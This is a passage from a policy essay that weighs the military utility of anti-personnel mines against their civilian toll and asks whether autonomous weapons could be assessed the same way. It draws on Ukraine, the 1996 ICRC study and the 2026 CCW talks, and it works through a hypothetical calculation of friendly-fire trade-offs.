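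Tollefsen and Evans argue that sensors can do the job better than mines, and note that some border systems work all year round in snow above the 60th parallel, roughly the latitude of Finland's south coast. Snow and floods can shift mines or make them fail. The argument for sensors is strong when the threat is smugglers or small groups of infiltrators. Against an invading brigade, a sensor helps only if guns, drones or soldiers respond to it, and Finland might worry that they would be busy, jammed or destroyed. The fair comparison is between a minefield covered by defensive fire and the same fire directed by better sensors, at the same total cost.

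Mines have also become more expensive. In 1994 the US State Department put the price of a landmine at $3, while the UN estimated that clearing one cost between $200 and $1,000. Finland's order works out at €100 per mine, far more than inflation explains. But Tollefsen and Evans make a poor comparison between a $2,000 surveillance system and an American mine-scattering artillery shell, which would cost about $13,500 at today's prices. Finland isn't buying those shells, and a surveillance system can't physically stop people as mines can.

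The Arms Control Association lists Lithuania and Poland, along with Finland, as future producers of anti-personnel mines. Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026) reports that Poland and Finland together intend to make millions of them.

### Evidence from Ukraine

The obvious example for defenders of mines is Ukraine's counter-offensive in the summer of 2023, which slowed badly in deep Russian minefields. Ukrainian brigades had mine ploughs and explosive hoses, as the Coalition had in Kuwait in 1991, but Russian artillery, helicopters and drones hit them as they tried to clear the mines. The contrast with 1991 confirms that a minefield under heavy fire is a serious obstacle even to an army with modern breaching equipment.

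It doesn't show how much of the delay anti-personnel mines caused. Without them, the engineers clearing a path would still have been working under fire.

Tollefsen and Evans cite analyses of the first 1,000 days of the war by the Russian defence ministry and the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, in which they found no significant evidence that anti-personnel mines had brought a measurable military advantage. But they also say that reports on the war rarely distinguish these mines from anti-tank mines, a difficulty Blagden also faced in 1996. Analysts who count the two together are unlikely to detect the effect of one, so the lack of evidence is a weaker reason to doubt the military value of anti-personnel mines than it first appears.

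Figures on drones have a similar limitation. Tollefsen and Evans quote estimates that drones cause up to 90% of armoured vehicle losses and 80% of troop casualties. These shares make it hard to argue that Ukraine's or Russia's defences depend mainly on mines. However, if a tank stops in front of a minefield and a drone then destroys it, the loss is counted only as a drone kill.

Tollefsen and Evans make a stronger argument about the oldest reason for using anti-personnel mines, which is to protect anti-tank mines. They point to a newer German anti-tank mine, the PARM NextGen, which attacks vehicles from beside their route and needs no such protection. An army with enough such weapons would lose little by giving up anti-personnel mines for that purpose.

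Drones may not simply replace mines, though. UN News (2025) reports signs that Ukraine used anti-personnel mines in 2024 and 2025, including some that drones apparently dropped. The United States also supplied Ukraine with such mines in 2024. Ukraine's army has more experience of drone warfare than almost any other, so its apparent willingness to use a banned weapon suggests that some commanders still find it useful. Much like the 1994 testimony, this is evidence of what commanders believe. They may also have used mines because they were short of shells or troops, rather than because they thought mines were better.

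The panel's judgement about the harm to people has held up much better. The Landmine Monitor of November 2026 recorded 6,929 people killed or injured by mines and unexploded ordnance in 2025, the most since 2020. About 84% were civilians. Myanmar, where both the army and its opponents use mines widely, had 1,891 casualties, according to the Associated Press' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Syria had 1,602, over 50% more than the year before, largely because civilians were returning home after the war.

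In November 2025, Tollefsen and Evans urged governments to have their own defence researchers assess, rigorously and openly, whether anti-personnel mines still have any military relevance. Finland could do this before it signs its contracts. Its army could run field trials in which troops try to breach belts of anti-tank mines, with and without simulated anti-personnel mines, under the same simulated fire, and measure the difference in delay and losses.

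## Could autonomous weapons be assessed in the same way?

Autonomous weapons, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Navies have long used such systems to shoot down incoming missiles, and drone makers are now developing software that recognises targets. Members of the CCW have discussed limits on these weapons since 2014. As with mines, some people say armies need them, and opponents have to decide whether to test that claim or argue that it is irrelevant.

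### The 2014 expert meeting and the officers' letter

In March 2014 the ICRC brought representatives of 21 states and 13 independent experts to Geneva for three days. The United States, Russia and China took part, though none of them had an officer on the 1996 panel. But the participants mainly exchanged opinions, as the mine experts had done in January 1994, and did not work through a record of past wars.

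The summary by the ICRC (2014) includes a section on military utility. One speaker thought that weapons with no human supervision might be useful in a few situations, such as an overwhelming attack or a critical mission on which the enemy had jammed the radio link. Another view was that supervised weapons would generally be more useful, because commanders need systematic control over the use of force. A speaker also doubted that autonomy would save money, given the likely costs of procurement and maintenance. One participant observed that remote-controlled weapons might provide many of the same advantages, which suggests assessing the added value of autonomy by comparing an autonomous weapon with the same weapon when a person chooses the target.

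Another participant urged a closer look at autonomous weapons already in service, to learn why armies had wanted them and what limits they had put on their use. This resembles the method of the 1996 study. In 2014, however, most of the available cases involved defence against missiles and rockets, or attacks on radars, usually in places with few civilians, so they provided little evidence about weapons that find and attack people in a town.

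Campaigners have also tried to recruit officers. *Military and killer robots*, a web page by Stop Killer Robots, the international coalition for a ban, carries an open letter by John MacBride, a retired lieutenant-colonel, for serving and former soldiers to sign. It features Lode Dewaegheneire, who spent more than 30 years in the Belgian Air Force and now advises Mines Action Canada. MacBride's letter offers arguments without data, whereas the 1996 study's conclusions, which officers endorsed, came with a survey of past wars.

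### What the two weapons have in common

Activists against autonomous weapons cited the Ottawa Treaty early in their campaign, according to *The Case for Regulating Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2015), but the comparison with mines is older than the campaign. Article 36, a group named after the rule on reviewing new weapons, points out in *Anti-vehicle mines, victim-activation and automated weapons* (2012) that vehicles set off anti-vehicle mines, so the mines tend to hit military and civilian vehicles alike. Bolton, Nash and Moyes, in *Ban autonomous armed robots*, extend the objection to any weapon triggered automatically by its victim's presence or proximity. In each case, the person who deploys the weapon does not know exactly whom it will strike, or when. American policy on autonomy in weapons expressly excludes mines, which suggests that its drafters saw the overlap.

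A mine's pressure plate cannot distinguish a soldier from a child, but an autonomous weapon's software might be able to. An assessment of autonomous weapons would therefore need to test how well the software makes that distinction, whereas a mine's trigger is fixed in this respect.

The 1996 study recommended putting a person between the sensor and the weapon. Its example was the South African border system, in which a soldier in an armoured post controlled fragmentation charges mounted on posts six metres high. Soldiers could switch the system off to let farmers and cattle through. The ICRC suggested that continuous sensors would detect almost every infiltrator, compared with the roughly 10% who would step on a mine. Such sensors would also detect almost every farmer, so protecting civilians depended on the soldier's decision.

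The claim that this barrier had caused no accidental deaths came from a single written submission, by Vernon Joynt. Even if the claim is correct, conditions differ for a drone crew. The barrier had a fixed control post and faced people on foot, while a drone crew may have a few seconds to decide and no working radio link.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Anti-personnel mines are a class of objects that an inspector can recognise, whereas autonomy is a function that engineers can add to many kinds of weapon. An operator may use it for one task and not for the next, and an autonomous drone can look the same as a remote-controlled one. Researchers therefore could not reach a single verdict on the utility of autonomous weapons. They would have to examine particular uses, such as intercepting missiles, attacking tanks under jamming or targeting individual soldiers.

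Mines also cause characteristic injuries, which surgeons could count. A drone's warhead causes the same wound whether a pilot or a program selected the target. Investigators would need the weapon's electronic records to tell which it was, and the army or manufacturer would normally control those records.

The claimed benefits are larger, too. Barbed wire and covering fire could do much of what a mine does, but no person can react to a salvo of missiles as fast as a computer. A weapon that needs no radio link can also keep working where a remote-controlled one fails. An assessor could not dismiss these claims by showing that autonomous weapons had never decided a war.

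Timing is another difficulty. Blagden could look back on more than fifty years of mine warfare. The ICRC (2026) wants rules on autonomous weapons before their use becomes widespread, and cites the CCW's ban on blinding lasers as a successful precedent. Governments that act this early will have little combat experience to study. If they wait for more experience, armies will by then have bought the weapons and built their plans around them.

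### Evidence from Ukraine

CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 think-tank report, draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. It reports that autonomous navigation raises the success rate of small attack drones, which a pilot steers by live video, from about 10–20% to 70–80%. Crews can often hit a target with one or two drones instead of eight or nine. One company's guidance module costs $50 to $100.

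However, highly skilled pilots already succeed 30 to 50% of the time. The success rate with the software is 1.4 to 2.7 times theirs. Much of the software's value comes from helping average crews match or outperform the best ones after half an hour to a day of training.

We can learn little from these figures about letting software choose targets. With the guidance systems CSIS describes, the pilot finds a target on the screen, confirms it and locks the drone onto it before the software takes over. In combat, the software can recognise targets from about 1 km away on average, while the portable jammers that protect valuable equipment reach only 200 to 300 metres. A drone can therefore lock on before jamming cuts its link to the pilot. The high success rates are for drones that attack with human approval, and a fully autonomous weapon would have to outperform those drones.

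Other Ukrainian successes were also less autonomous than they might seem. In December 2024, dozens of ground robots and drones attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi without infantry, but people operated all of them remotely. The long-range Lyutyi drone reportedly accounts for up to 80% of successful attacks on Russian oil refineries, but its final approach is mainly manual.

In *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (June 2025), Stepanenko describes Russia and Ukraine as still racing to develop AI drones that could get around jamming and reduce their need for operators. The technology has advanced since then. In November 2026, the director of Stop Killer Robots said that armies were deploying autonomous weapons technology on the battlefield.

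Jamming has other remedies. According to *Russian Drone Warfare* (2025), Russia was the first to use attack drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which resists jamming. The cable limits where a drone can fly but keeps the pilot in control, so an assessor should count it as a substitute for autonomy.

### Numbers and planning

Success rates per drone don't measure one possible benefit of autonomy, which is greater numbers. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, a RAND Corporation report by Burdette and colleagues (2026), advises the US military to look for uses of AI that exploit mass and deception, among other things. ScienceBlog's *The next war will be won by whoever has the most expendable* describes the report's central result, in which 950 cheap drones defeat a force of better ones in a mathematical model that dates back to the First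 World War. In the best-known model from that period, by the engineer Frederick Lanchester, a force's strength rises in proportion to the quality of its units but with the square of their number, so twice as many drones can match opponents that are four times as good.

Software that flies drones could matter a great deal to an army with more drones than pilots. But this is a theoretical result, and it does not require the software to choose targets. One person might approve targets for several drones, at least until the attack moved too fast.

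An army could assess AI that plans operations by giving similar teams the same planning problem, some with the software and some without it, and comparing how many targets they find and how good their choices are. Hit rates are no help in judging this kind of AI. Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) reports that the United States struck more than 13,000 targets in its war on Iran, and used AI to combine intelligence, prioritise targets and put together strike packages. We can't tell from that total how many targets the same staff would have found without AI, or how good their choices would have been.

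### Costs to the user

Landmines killed soldiers on the side that laid them, and autonomous weapons could also harm the forces that use them. Stop Killer Robots warns of friendly fire, hacking and uncontrolled escalation, but gives no rates for them. It cites a 2012 experiment in which researchers diverted an unmanned aircraft with a fake GPS signal. Remote-controlled aircraft can have the same weakness, so autonomy is not necessarily the cause.

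Speakers at the 2014 meeting also said that opposing autonomous weapons might interact unpredictably, that allies might have different rules for using them, and that an army using them against insurgents might lose the support of local people.

Trials could measure friendly fire, but they would have to be large. If a drone flies 300 test missions without attacking its own side, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%. When no accidents occur, dividing three by the number of trials gives an approximate upper limit at 95% confidence. At a 1% rate, an army flying 10,000 missions would expect about 100 attacks on its own forces. Escalation is much harder to measure, because a single rare incident might start or widen a war. War games can show how officers think they would respond to such an incident, but not how often one would occur.

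### A hypothetical example

Suppose an army has two versions of the same drone. In both, an operator approves the target whenever the radio link works. If jamming cuts the link before the operator has approved a target, the first version abandons the attack and the second chooses a target itself. The two differ only on these missions, so any value autonomy adds comes from them.

Suppose also that the second version hits a proper target on 60% of jammed missions and its own side on 3%, and that commanders would give up five hits to avoid one such accident. Every 100 jammed missions are then worth 60 − (5 × 3) = 45 hits. The last column of the table covers the case where fibre-optic cables keep the link working on half of the jammed missions.

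| Share of missions jammed | Extra hits per 100 missions | After deducting friendly fire | If cables save half the links |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 | 4.5 | 2.25 |
| 50% | 30 | 22.5 | 11.25 |
| 80% | 48 | 36 | 18 |

The added value rises in proportion to the share of missions jammed. Daniels (2026), in *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, advises the US military to assume that connectivity will be poor or nonexistent in most future operations. If so, the lower rows are more relevant. But if the friendly-fire rate were 12% instead of 3%, the added value would be zero no matter how much the enemy jammed. The calculation also leaves out harm to civilians, which requires a separate legal and moral judgement.

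### Designing a real assessment

Assessors should compare drones with the same airframe, warhead and guidance, and vary only whether a person approves the target. If they compared an autonomous drone with a manually flown one, they would credit autonomy with gains that guidance software already provides.

Assessors would also need combat data. The 1996 study used only open sources, and some of the people CSIS interviewed had products to sell. Ukraine's military lets companies train their software on selected battlefield data in a protected environment, and it could give independent assessors access on similar terms. *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, published by the US Army War College, recommends judging weapons by their cost per effect and running controlled battlefield experiments with allies. It aims to help the United States adopt new systems faster, but such experiments would also be useful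 for an assessment if the armies recorded accidents and failed missions as carefully as successes.

The officers involved should come from several countries, including some that are developing these weapons and some that want to ban them. Before they see any results, they should publish their question, their measure of success and the drawbacks they intend to subtract from any military benefit. The ICRC has already called for rules on autonomous weapons, so a joint study by governments on both sides of the argument would be harder to dismiss than one the ICRC commissioned.

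Any verdict on autonomous weapons would soon go out of date. A mine from the 1960s worked in much the same way in 1996, but Ukrainian engineers keep retraining their software to cope with new decoys and camouflage. Assessors would have to repeat their tests after major changes and state which version each result applied to.

### If the weapons prove useful

Evidence of high utility would make it hard to argue that armies could give up autonomous weapons without losing much militarily. It would weaken the legal case against them less, because utility counts most under the rule against unnecessary suffering. That rule does not fit autonomous weapons well, since autonomy does not change the injuries a weapon causes.

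The rule of distinction applies however useful a weapon is, and whether an autonomous weapon can comply with it depends partly on the software. In 2014 the ICRC reported that software could not make the judgements the law requires and was unlikely to be able to in the foreseeable future. AI has improved greatly since then, so a case for a ban that relies only on machines making mistakes could weaken.

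The argument from human dignity holds that a machine should not decide to kill a person, even a lawful target, however useful or accurate the weapon is. But some participants in 2014 suggested that there may be a duty to develop technology that could reduce the harm of war to soldiers and civilians. If autonomous weapons did kill fewer civilians, these two principles would conflict, and a utility study could not show which should prevail. Accountability is also a concern, because courts may find nobody who had the knowledge or intent needed for a war crime conviction. Governments might reduce that problem with new rules on liability, but better combat performance would not solve it.

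Some objections become stronger as the weapons become more useful. Human Rights Watch (2016) argues that even the expected military advantages of autonomous weapons could create unjustifiable risks. For instance, a government that can attack without endangering its own soldiers may be more willing to go to war. MacBride accepts that autonomous weapons might save soldiers' lives if the enemy had none, but says that if one side has them, so will the other. Each army might then find them very useful, even though both would be safer without them. A ban could help if each side trusted the other to comply, but such trust is hard to establish when the banned feature is software. The recent withdrawals from the Ottawa Treaty also show how quickly a perceived threat can lead a government to abandon a ban.

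A partial ban might be easier to defend. Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, but warns that this would not address every concern. The Ottawa Treaty draws a similar line between anti-personnel and anti-tank mines. Speakers in 2014 thought autonomy was most clearly useful for defence against military objects. They expected serious problems with using it against people in complex surroundings, where a weapon would have to recognise someone who was wounded or surrendering. If an assessment confirmed that the military case for targeting people was the weakest, governments could ban that use and restrict others.

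### The talks agreed in November 2026

An expert group of the CCW agreed on the basic elements of possible rules on 4 September 2026, according to the Permanent Representation of Italy to the Conference on Disarmament (2026). By the halfway point of the review conference that November, 98 states had backed a binding agreement, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Løvold (2026), a supporter of a treaty, writes in the critical account *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that the text became weaker overnight. Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were removed.

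On 21 November the 128 parties agreed to "elaborate" an instrument over the next two years. The conference's president, Julien Thoni, said the process should establish which weapons the law already forbids and which ones states could regulate, according to The New Indian Express's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). A utility assessment would be most useful in discussing regulation, where governments have to decide what their forces would lose under a restriction. Two years should be enough for a first study of one or two specific uses. The ICRC's study took only about three months from the library search to the panel's conclusions, although negotiating access to secret data would take longer.

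The parties must still decide by consensus, so a single government can again block restrictions. Le Poidevin reported for Reuters earlier in 2026 that the chair of the expert group, Robert in den Bosch, had warned that some countries might pursue a separate treaty if the CCW's parties could not agree. Those countries could go ahead without settling the military argument, as the states in the Ottawa process did. They would still need to persuade Russia and the United States to join for the treaty to bind those two countries.
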